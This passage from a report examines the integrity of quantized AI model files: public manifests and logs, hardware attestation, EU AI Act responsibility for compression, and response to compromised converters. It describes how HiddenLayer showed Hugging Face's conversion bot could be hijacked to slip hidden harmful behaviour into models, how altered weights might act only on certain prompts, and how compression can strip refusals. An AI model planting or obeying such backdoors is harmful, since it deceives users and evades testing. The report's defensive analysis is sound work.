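Once a manifest is public, other people can test it and share the results. Liu and Tsai propose publishing the results in an append-only log, a public record that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to alter or remove old ones unnoticed. In practice, the process could work like this:

1. The publisher posts the compressed file, its inputs and the signed manifest.
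2. An independent party downloads the inputs and checks their hashes against the manifest.
3. That party repeats the compression and compares the output with the hashes in the manifest.
4. The party signs a short statement with the manifest's hash, the result and the environment used for the rebuild, and submits it to the log.
5. A user's software hashes the downloaded file and looks for signed results about it.

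Sigstore already runs such a log, Rekor, for signing events. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* explains that the signing library can check a proof that an entry is in the log. Such logs typically combine the hashes of their entries in pairs, then repeat this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log.

Suppose a user wants to confirm that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries. The log supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. With these and entry 3, the user's software can recalculate the final hash and compare it with the published one. The proof takes three hashes for eight entries and only about 20 for a million, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, so the user doesn't have to download the log.

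Removing or altering an old entry would change the hashes that depend on it. People who kept an earlier final hash could detect this, so the log needs independent observers. Publishers should watch it too, as Red Hat advises signers to look for unexpected entries under their own identity, which could mean someone else has gained access to their account.

A log preserves statements but doesn't test whether they are true. A dishonest publisher could open ten accounts and report ten matches, so the number of matches means little unless the user has a reason to trust the people who reported them. A mismatch report could also be mistaken or malicious, but others can check any report by repeating the work.

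The log would also help against an attack on a single user. If someone sent an altered file to one company while everyone else received the genuine one, the log would have no results for the altered file's hash. The company would notice only if its software required logged results before loading a model. Until many files have results in a log, such a rule would also block most legitimate models.

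### Hardware attestation when exact repetition fails

Some files may never have a match to publish, particularly those from quantizers that run on graphics cards. For these, the publisher can run the quantizer in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from other software on the machine. The hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A checker then compares the program's hash with those of approved quantizers, and the output's hash with that of the downloaded file.

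The publisher has to record and sign the compression step when compressing the model. Attestation cannot establish the origin of an older file unless the publisher makes the file again and the new one happens to match.

Liu and Tsai treat attestation as a fallback and list its assumptions. The hardware must isolate the program, and the signed statement must be impossible to forge and must accurately describe the program and its settings. Someone must also have decided, by other means, that the approved quantizer is acceptable.

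Because of that last assumption, attestation can't show that the tool is correct. If an approved quantizer had a bug that swapped two blocks of weights, the hardware would still confirm that the approved program ran on the right inputs, and that statement would be true. The hardware has no information about what the output should have been. The broken Ollama files that Patodiya reproduced exactly would also have passed attestation if the quantizer that made them had been on the approved list.

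It also matters which source code the approved program was built from. Liu and Tsai cite research on "attestable builds", in which trusted hardware runs the compiler and records which source code was compiled. Combining this with an attested compression would link the compressed file to published source code that people can inspect, but would not show that the code is free of faults.

Existing proposals use hardware attestation mainly for running a model. Sharif's draft has a field for it in the deployment record but none in the quantization record. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, another individual draft (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), describes a signed receipt that links an answer to a model's identity and to hashes of the input and output. The receipt is only evidence, which somebody still has to evaluate. If a host issued such receipts and identified the model by the hash of its file, an API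 customer could look up that file's manifest and any match results. The customer would then have evidence about the compression without access to the weights.

### What this would cost volunteers

Volunteers publish many of the most popular compressed files, and nobody appears to have measured how much work these records would take them. Most of that work uses familiar tools, so it can still be roughly estimated.

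Signing is probably the easiest part. The volunteer installs a Python package, runs one command and logs in to an existing account. Hashing a 14 GB file takes about half a minute on a disk that reads 500 MB per second. Privacy may be a greater concern than time, since the public log contains the signer's identity. Volunteers who publish under a pseudonym may prefer a separate account or a key of their own.

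Sharing the inputs takes more time. At 20 megabits per second, uploading the 16-bit file for a 7-billion-weight model takes about an hour and a half. But many publishers already share these files. In the census, 111 of the 198 repositories had a full-precision GGUF file, along with the importance matrix if there was any record of one. Their publishers would mainly need to add the manifest.

A script could write the manifests for a publisher who offers many compressed versions of one model, such as bartowski's 23 versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Writing that many by hand would be tedious. Versions made together would share the same source weights and build environment, and often the same matrix, so the script could fill in those entries once and then add the recipe and output hashes for each file. It could also sign the results, since Red Hat's documentation covers automatic signing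 from services such as GitHub Actions.

To repeat the compression of a 7-billion-weight model, people need to download the 16-bit file and the matrix. They do not need the compressed file, because they can compare their output with the hashes in the manifest. They do not need a data centre either. Liu and Tsai did their experiments on one Apple computer and one Linux workstation, with models of up to 14 billion weights. The largest open models would need much more storage and bandwidth, and volunteers may not be able to cover every version.

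Hardware attestation is likely to be the most expensive option for an individual. Someone whose home computer lacks a suitable processor would have to rent a machine that has one and move the weights there. Attestation makes more sense for companies and hosted services.

Volunteers would have the least to do if the software created the record automatically. Liu and Tsai recommend that llama.cpp and the GGUF format record the quantizer's version and build settings. A hosted service such as GGUF-my-repo could produce a complete manifest for every model it compresses, since it controls both the inputs and the build environment.

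## Who is responsible for the compression step

Better records would show who did what to a model, but few rules require anyone to keep them or to test the compressed model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer remains responsible for the versions it compresses itself. Others who compress the model almost never take on the developer's duties, because the European Commission mainly considers how much computation a change used, and compression uses very little. Any other responsibility depends largely on contracts and on whether the model is used for something the Act treats as high-risk.

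The table sets out the position of the six parties involved. As in earlier tables, "not checked" means there was no search.

| Party | What it can check | What it has promised | What EU law or contract requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own compressed versions, against the original and its safety tests | Varies: Moonshot AI tests hosts, NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue; safety frameworks not checked | Provider duties for the model, including versions it compresses itself; fewer duties for most open models |
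| Tool maintainer | Whether the tool's output is correct and repeatable | For llama.cpp, a security policy but no warranty | Little for free open-source tools, more for commercial ones |
| Party that quantized the model | The inputs, the settings and the finished file | Usually only what the model card says | Licence terms; provider duties only after a very large modification |
| Registry | Every uploaded file, at least briefly | Terms of service not checked | Storing someone else's upload does not make it the provider |
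| Host | The weights it serves and its own software | Sometimes a declared precision | Mainly its contract with the customer |
| Deployer | The model in its actual use | Whatever it tells its own users | Duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |

### When compression makes someone a model's provider

The AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

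A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The research group Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above that training threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause, and places further duties on its provider.

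The European Commission mentions quantization as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. If Alibaba publishes a 4-bit version of Qwen, or pays a contractor to make one, Alibaba is still the provider and must keep any documentation it owes up to date for that version too.

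Someone who compresses the model independently is a "downstream modifier". The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third test and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

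### A worked example

Suppose that a developer trained a model with 7 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. For models of this type, the Commission accepts an estimate of six operations per weight per token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 1.4 × 10²³. A volunteer then calibrates the model on 51,200 tokens to make an importance matrix. Training runs each token forwards through the model and then works backwards to adjust the weights, but calibration needs only the forward pass, which takes about two of the six operations:

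2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 51,200 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The threshold is nearly 200 million times larger. The quantizer's search for scales makes no practical difference, because even at 1,000 operations per weight it would add only 7 × 10¹² operations.

| Step | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 300% |
| One-third threshold | – | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100% |
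| Further training, for example to repair lost refusals | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| Calibration | 51,200 | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0000005% |

To reach the threshold by calibration alone, the volunteer would have to run the model on 10 trillion tokens, as many as the developer used for training. Further training would reach it at about 3.3 trillion tokens. Using 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic would not lower the operation count, because the Commission counts every operation the same at any precision.

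Calibration may not count as training compute. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission's definition covers only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights, and an importance matrix only influences how the quantizer rounds them.

Some developers do not disclose how much computation they used. If the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The lower figure is more than 40 million times the computation used for calibration in this example.

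### What the compute test leaves out

The Commission chose this test because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That is reasonable for further training, but compression can change behaviour greatly with hardly any computation. In Kadadekar's tests, small models stopped refusing requests they had refused before compression.

The one-third figure is only indicative, and the European Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could decide that a compressed version had changed significantly even though compression took little computation. But the FAQ presents the figure as the deciding test. It is also doubtful that a small model's loss of refusals would count as a significant change, since refusing is not obviously a capability and systemic risk concerns only the most capable models.

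Another reason volunteers may fall outside the Act's model rules is that a party places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. Commercial activity can include giving a model away. Someone who quantizes models as a hobby may not meet this condition, but a company that does so to attract users to its software probably would.

If a modifier did become the provider, its duties would cover only the modification. For example, it would update the existing documentation with information about its changes to the model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one did too, and the modifier would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

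A company can also become a model's provider regardless of how much computation it uses. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where the model can be distributed or used, the Commission considers a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU to be the model's provider. A deployer who downloads a compressed copy should therefore read the original developer's licence, since the copy's page may not repeat the exclusion.

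Responsibility is clearer for registries. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is the provider. The guidelines do not discuss a registry's hosted quantizer, where the user chooses the model and the registry's computers compress it. For the similar question of whether the original provider or its customer has modified a model, the Commission suggests considering who controls the weights. But quantization takes so little computation that neither the registry nor the user is likely to become the provider.

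### What developers owe the people who compress their models

A provider normally has to give documentation to companies that build its model into their products. Most open models are exempt, but those with systemic risk are not. To qualify, the developer must release the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence, and must not charge for the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but neither helps anyone test a compressed version.

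The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, request its recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can also file a complaint against its provider. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

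The guidelines may change, since the Commission says it will review them as the technology develops. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law firm's summary, dates guidelines on the same subject 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's text. The later date is probably a mistake, but anyone who relies on the one-third test should check for a newer version.

### When compression changes a high-risk system

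The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from models. A system is a product built around a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Systems used in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure can count as high-risk, and their providers must meet requirements including accuracy and robustness. Mondaq reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

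Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or other party can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it. The 2024 text defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. The definition has no computation threshold, so compression could qualify.

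Suppose a company sells a program for ranking job applicants, which it assessed with a 16-bit model. A customer replaces the model with a 4-bit version to run the program on cheaper hardware. The seller did not plan for this change, so who is responsible depends on whether the program still meets the requirements. If the customer has tested both versions and found that their results stay within a strict margin of each other, including for each group of applicants, it has good evidence that the program still meets them. If accuracy has fallen, the customer may have become the provider and taken on the seller's duties.

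The seller can prevent this uncertainty by assessing a 4-bit version before the sale and listing the hash of the approved file in the instructions. Switching to that file would then be a planned change.

According to Mondaq, the rules will apply to systems already in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether switching from 16 bits to 4 counts as a significant design change, so a deployer planning the switch should consider making it, and testing the result, before December 2027.

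### How the Code of Practice treats model versions

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to help show that they comply with the Act. The code would not cover the model in the worked example, whose training took less than a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the code, one model can have many versions. When a signatory assesses systemic risk, "model" includes the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that are "used widely".

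A popular 4-bit version could easily count as widely used, but the definition leaves open whether the developer must have made it. The code defines use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", which suggests a broad reading, but the Commission's guidelines treat changes by other parties separately. A developer's duty to consider its own compressed versions is therefore clearer than any duty to consider a volunteer's.

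Signatories also submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ. A developer that releases both a 16-bit and a 4-bit version must therefore describe both.

The code requires a signatory to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for considering the risks acceptable no longer holds, so not every change to a model requires a new assessment. The examples Samwald and colleagues give include further training, access to new tools and more computation when the model runs. Compression is not among them, but a material change in behaviour would count whatever caused it. If a deliberate change requires an update, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the new version.

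A developer that has not tested a compressed version, however, may have no reason to believe that anything has changed. Signatories also commit to running lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. Listing compression as a trigger point would solve this problem.

Another provision lets a signatory avoid some of the code's requirements, such as giving outside evaluators access, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Compression usually leaves scores the same or lowers them, so a compressed version would often meet this condition even if it had stopped refusing many harmful requests. A further condition rules out known differences in safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, but this protects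 the public only if someone has measured how often the compressed version refuses such requests.

Outside evaluators might not test the compressed version. The code requires signatories to give them access to the most capable version of a model and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Those are sensible choices for finding the worst a model can do, but most people might run a different version.

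The EU GPAI Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility within their organisations for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning these roles within one company. The checklist does not divide responsibility between a developer and whoever compresses its model, but a developer could still use it to make a named manager responsible for compressed releases.

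### Free tools, commercial tools and licences

Free tools come with very few guarantees. llama.cpp uses the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", without a warranty, and disclaims liability. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for model weights, has similar terms. These disclaimers may not hold in every country or against every kind of claim. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law.

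Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who distributes modified files to state prominently that they changed them. This is the closest either licence comes to requiring a record of compression, but the single line "quantized from the original" would probably be enough.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components on the information and help they will give. But the 2024 text exempts suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a high-risk system with llama.cpp therefore cannot use this article to demand help from the project's maintainers.

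The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. As adopted in 2024, it places most duties on manufacturers that supply products commercially, and the main duties start in December 2027. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". A company that sells a quantizer as part of a product could therefore have full duties, while volunteers who publish the same quantizer could have few or none.

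Even the full duties under the Cyber Resilience Act would leave the same gap as a security audit, because they cover security rather than whether the output is correct. A customer who needs the converted model to be accurate should make accuracy a requirement in the contract.

Developers can use their licences to pass responsibility on. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests that a commercial licence could state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. A volunteer who accepted such a licence might have contractual obligations to the developer beyond what the Commission's guidelines would require. The clause would not bind the Commission, which applies its own test.

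Orrick warns that extra terms of this kind could be risky for open models, because a developer qualifies for the open-source exemption only if people can freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict particular dangerous uses, but says people must be free to alter the model without payment or other restrictions. A developer might therefore lose its exemption if it added a clause requiring everyone to retest compressed versions. Publishing a recommended test would avoid that risk, but nobody would have to run it.

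### US rules, international guidance and developers' policies

Other texts that may assign some of this work include NIST's SP 800-218A on secure development of AI models, OWASP's entry on supply-chain risks, joint guidance from national cyber agencies, Illinois's SB 315, and the White House accord of September 2026. These texts and individual developers' safety frameworks were not searched for this report, so their absence from the table is not evidence that they ignore compression.

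It matters whether an audit covers only the original model or every version the developer releases. Even an audit of every released version would not automatically cover a file that someone else compressed later. The most useful thing to look for in a developer's safety framework is a commitment to repeat safety tests after compression and before release. A general promise to test "the model" does not specify which version will be tested.

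### What NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face could change

Hugging Face has considerable influence over compression. It stores the files, hosts a quantization service, and chooses a compression level for Ollama users who don't specify one. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026).

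NVIDIA and Hugging Face are still separate companies, though NVIDIA has been a minority shareholder in Hugging Face since 2023. They hope to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?*. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

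NVIDIA already makes a quantizer, a compiler, software for serving models, and the chips that many models run on. After the sale, it could supply a deployer with everything from the model file to the hardware. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' hardware and that nobody will need NVIDIA's chips to use it. The Indian Express reports that commentators still saw a risk that models on the site would run fastest on NVIDIA hardware.

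For compressed models, NVIDIA could favour its own products without breaking the promise of access. For example, the registry could recommend number formats that suit NVIDIA's chips, or its hosted quantizer could add those formats first. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to do this, but defaults matter because many users never change them.

The purchase would not give NVIDIA control of every tool. Anyone can copy llama.cpp's code and continue developing it, and safetensors now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. The registry is harder to replace, because a rival would need to attract both publishers and users. Deployers can reduce their dependence on it by keeping their own copies of the checkpoint, the importance matrix and the version of the quantizer they used. NVIDIA's ownership could also have benefits, since the company already signs models in its own catalogue and could extend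 the practice to Hugging Face.

### Who should have to test compressed models

Under the EU rules described here, a model compressed by a stranger can reach thousands of users without anyone having a clear duty to test it. Governments or companies could give that duty to deployers, registries or developers.

Only deployers know what the model is for and which mistakes would cause harm. They also know which hardware they will use, and hardware made a large difference to two of the files Patodiya tested. But checking a compressed model properly requires comparing it with the original, and many deployers choose a compressed version because they can't run the original. Those who use an API have neither file. If each deployer ran its own checks, thousands of them would also repeat much of the same work.

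A registry could test a file once on behalf of everyone who downloads it. At Patodiya's price of about one cent per file, a short screen of the roughly 219,000 GGUF files in Hodgkinson's survey would cost about $2,200. The actual cost would be higher, because that price is for files of up to 8 GB and some models would need a high-precision version for comparison.

However, users could mistake a pass for approval, even though a compressed model might solve every coding task after losing most of its refusals. A registry can't test thoroughly for every possible use, and if it were liable for what it missed, it might remove small publishers' files rather than test them.

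Developers are in the best position to repeat their own safety tests, and they know which tokenizer and chat template the model needs. Since they can expect people to compress an open model, it seems fair to ask them to test common formats before release. But they can't test files that don't exist yet, and Wang and Buyya found that different publishers' versions of a model are rarely identical. If developers were responsible for all these versions, some might stop releasing weights.

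Whoever quantized the model has the inputs, the settings and usually the 16-bit version, so they could do the comparison more easily than most deployers. But many of these publishers are unpaid and might stop publishing if the law required thousands of test questions for each file. Asking them for a complete record is more realistic, especially if the quantization tool produces it automatically.

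Dividing the work therefore makes more sense than giving it all to one party. Developers could test and sign a few compressed versions of their own and publish the original model's answers to every test question. Deployers could then compare another publisher's file with those answers without running the original, as long as they tested it the same way. Registries could screen for broken files and state what the screen covers. Deployers would still make the final decision, because a change that does not matter in a writing assistant could be unacceptable in a program that ranks job applicants.

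Companies that pay for a compressed model can assign responsibility for the compression step in their contracts, without waiting for legislation. A contract can specify the hash of the accepted file, the tests the file has to pass, and who must repeat those tests if the file changes.

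## Responding to a compromised converter

Contracts and tests mostly assume the conversion tools do what their developers intended. If an attacker takes control of a converter or quantizer, every file it makes from then on is suspect, including files others have already copied. In 2024 security researchers showed that this could have happened on Hugging Face. Attackers have since put malicious code into several packages that people use to export or serve models, but a search found no public case in which a compromised tool altered a model's weights. Maintainers and registries usually removed the bad packages within hours. Finding every file a bad quantizer had made would take much longer, because few publishers record which version they used.

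### The Hugging Face conversion service

Hugging Face runs a free service that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. An official bot then offers the converted file to the model's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an outsider could take over the service. The attacker could then have:

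- replaced or degraded any model that went through the service, or given it a hidden harmful behaviour, with no sign of this to the user
- sent pull requests in the bot's name to any public repository on the site
- stolen the access token of anyone who converted a private repository, and with it their private models and datasets

Hugging Face had more than 500,000 models at the time, and the bot had already made 42,657 pull requests. Neither number is a count of damaged models. An owner still had to accept each pull request, though HiddenLayer found that owners widely did so because they trusted the bot. Google and Microsoft had accepted its changes to some popular models, which were downloaded 16.3 million times in one month. HiddenLayer's press release *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) also mentions 905 models from Google and Microsoft,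 but that is the number the two companies hosted, not the number they had converted.

HiddenLayer stopped once it had confirmed the flaw and did not take the bot's token. It saw no sign of tampering in the Google model it used as an example, but it could not rule out that someone else had already exploited the service. Trail of Bits (2023) had reported eleven months earlier that the underlying conversion utility was unsafe.

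HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) includes no reply from Hugging Face, and a search found no public account of whether the company checked the files the bot had already converted. The service was running in both June 2024 and March 2026. By March 2026, the script Hugging Face uses loaded only weights from a PyTorch file, which addresses the flaw Trail of Bits had reported, and compared every converted block of weights with the original. It is unclear when the company made these changes.

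The comparison runs inside the program that does the conversion, so it would offer little protection if an attacker controlled that program. A separate program on another machine could repeat the comparison, because converting to safetensors should leave every number unchanged. Hugging Face would also know which files to check, since the bot's name is on every pull request, but quantized files have no equivalent record.

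### Compromised packages

Python programmers usually install packages from PyPI, the Python Package Index. The table lists four confirmed compromises of packages used with AI models.

| Package | Date | How long the bad versions were available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, which trains image models and exports them to other formats | 4–7 December 2024 | More than 12 hours | Unknown |
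| LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models | March 2026 | 46 minutes, or 2 hours 32 minutes | 46,996, or more than 119,000 |
| Xinference, which serves models | 22 April 2026 | Less than a day | Unknown |
| LiteLLM | 21 October 2026 | About two hours | Unknown |

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious Ultralytics releases used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024) cites almost 60 million downloads, but that figure counts every download of the library over its lifetime. The remedy was to remove the four malicious versions from PyPI.

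For LiteLLM's first compromise, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted downloads from the malicious upload until PyPI quarantined the package, which blocked installation. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays Daniel Hnyk's count, which used PyPI's public download data and covered a shorter period. Both count downloads, so an automated system that reinstalled the package ten times would count ten times. The malware collected passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March and listed checksums for the older releases that the team had verified.

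Xinference's maintainers withdrew three versions after users reported suspicious behaviour, according to Satou's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026). NSFOCUS's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Poisoning Warning* (2026) puts the package's total downloads at more than 680,000, but nobody has published a count for the withdrawn versions. OX Security's *Xinference allegedly hacked by TeamPCP* (2026) advised affected users to go back to 2.5.0, the last clean version, and change their keys.

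LiteLLM's October compromise also reached its Docker images, which are ready-made copies of the software and everything it needs to run. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the malware stole cloud credentials and keys for AI services. Neely's *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (2026) summarises the maintainers' account, which says the project's official release system built and signed the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would therefore have found nothing wrong. The maintainers removed the releases and published a timeline.

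None of these four cases is from 2025. The closest case from that year involved a malicious model repository rather than a compromised package. HiddenLayer says that in May 2025 it found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository with over 200,000 downloads in the previous day.

### Malware on the machine and altered weights

Malware on a user's machine and altered weights need different remedies. Someone who installed a malicious LiteLLM version has to clean the computer and replace every key the malware could have read. Someone who downloaded a model from a compromised quantizer may have a clean computer, but the model may give harmful answers on any machine that runs it. Reinstalling the software would not repair the model.

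An attacker who steals a publisher's Hugging Face token could replace their models. The October LiteLLM malware also ran in every Python program on an affected machine, even those that never used LiteLLM, so it would have run in any Python converter there. There is no report that it changed any models, but a publisher whose machine was affected should recheck the files made on it.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has altered weights this way. Users noticed the malicious packages quickly, and PyPI received its first report on LiteLLM 79 minutes after the upload. A quantizer that only changed a few weights would give users much less to notice. Even complaints about bad output might not expose the tampering, because ordinary faults also cause bad output. By June 2024, users of Hugging Face's conversion service had reported a Llama 2 conversion that changed the model's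 output and a pull request with missing weights, and nothing suggests that either involved tampering.

In July 2026 an intruder gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face verified that its published packages and container images were clean. For public models, the disclosure says only that the company found no evidence of tampering, and it does not describe how the company checked.

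### The order of the response

| Step | Who can act | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the affected version | Tool maintainer, package registry, hosted services | A list of other programs that include the tool |
| Fix the dates of exposure | Tool maintainer, package registry | The time of the first alteration |
| Find every file it made | Publishers, hosted services, model registry | The quantizer version used for each file |
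| Rebuild with a clean tool | Publisher, or anyone with the inputs | The 16-bit file, importance matrix and build environment |
| Retest | Publisher, deployer | What the alteration was meant to do |
| Withdraw bad copies | Publisher, model registry, API hosts | Copies under other names |
| Notify users | All of the above | Who has the file |

A short public warning should go out at the start, even though the full notice comes last. Users can stop loading suspect files before anyone knows exactly which ones are bad.

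### A worked case

Suppose llama.cpp's maintainers announce on 15 September that a release from 1 September altered the weights of some models it quantized. The release and dates are invented, but the example uses real records from the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's census. Only 19 of those repositories' model cards name the llama.cpp release used.

The maintainers remove the compromised release, and publishers stop using it. Hosted services also have to check their own copies. GGUF-my-repo, for example, updates every six hours and could have picked up the bad code on the first day. Other programs may include llama.cpp's quantizing code, and removing the release does not change those copies. The October LiteLLM response had a similar problem because the malware was in Docker images as well as on PyPI.

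The maintainers then need to establish when the bad code first became available to users. Records from the release process can help. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how, in the Ultralytics case, public signing logs linked the first bad versions to the project's normal release process. Investigators could therefore concentrate on the source code and the build. The later versions had no matching records, which suggested that someone had uploaded them with an old access token.

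If the bad code was only in llama.cpp's ready-made program and not in its source, publishers who compiled the same release themselves are safe. A model card that gives only a release number does not show whether the publisher compiled the program or downloaded it.

The starting date is more useful than the end date. A file uploaded before 1 September cannot have come from the bad release, but a publisher who missed the announcement could still be using it in November. With invented numbers for the upload dates, the 198 repositories might divide like this:

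| What the records show | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Card names a different release | 17 |
| Card names the bad release | 2 |
| No release named, all files uploaded before 1 September | 140 |
| No release named, some files uploaded later | 39 |

The model cards alone would leave 181 repositories under suspicion (the 2 that name the bad release and the 179 that name none). Upload dates reduce this to 41. The 17 repositories in the first row are probably safe, but a card can be out of date if the publisher later replaced some of the files. Two publishers account for nearly all the cards that name a release, so two messages could confirm those cards. Even asking all 61 publishers is practical, although some may not answer or remember.

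For the remaining files, a checker can repeat the quantization twice, once with a clean copy of the same release and once with the bad release on an isolated machine:

| Matches the clean output | Matches the bad output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The file is good |
| Yes | Yes | The bad release did not change this model |
| No | Yes | The file is bad |
| No | No | Unresolved |

Honest rebuilds can also differ, so the last result is not evidence of tampering. Liu and Tsai suggest that when only a few build environments are plausible, a checker can try them all and accept a file that matches any honest output. If the 41 repositories share their inputs as often as those in the whole census (56%), checkers could attempt this for about 23 of them without the publisher's help.

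If the attacker also altered the converter or the calibration tool, the publisher's 16-bit file or importance matrix may be bad, and rebuilding from them would repeat the damage. The publisher should instead start again from the developer's signed checkpoint. A file built with a recalculated matrix is unlikely to match the old one even if the old one was good, so replacing the old file is easier than trying to prove it is sound.

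The replacement file needs the usual comparison with the original model. Testing the old file is much less informative, because the attacker may have designed the alteration to take effect only on certain prompts. The file could then pass every ordinary test, so a good score is no reason to keep using it.

Publishers should withdraw the bad files with a public notice, because replacing a file under the same name protects new users but does not alert people who already have the old one. The notice should give the hashes of the old and new files and the dates of exposure. It should also state whether the compromised converter could have harmed the machines that ran it, because the people who quantized the models may need to replace their keys even if the people who downloaded them do not.

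### Is ordinary incident practice enough?

One objection is that a compromised converter needs no special response. Every confirmed case was ordinary malware, and registries removed the packages and maintainers published clean ones, as they would for any other malware. PyPI also recommends two precautions that work for any package. A lock file fixes the exact version and hash of everything a project installs, and a "cooldown" setting ignores any version less than, say, three days old. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically, so these precautions could have protected many users.

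The objection is right about the first two steps of the response. Anyone who runs a hosted quantizer could adopt a cooldown now. In the March LiteLLM case, bad code was available for 2 hours 32 minutes. A service that updated every six hours would have had about a 42% chance of picking it up (152 minutes out of 360), while one that waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided it. But fixes would also arrive three days late unless someone made an exception for them.

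A cooldown before installing a new release only helps if somebody notices the problem during that time. The compromised packages stole keys or used up processing power, and people found them within hours or days. Altered weights might take months to discover, and by then a cautious publisher would have installed the bad version along with everyone else.

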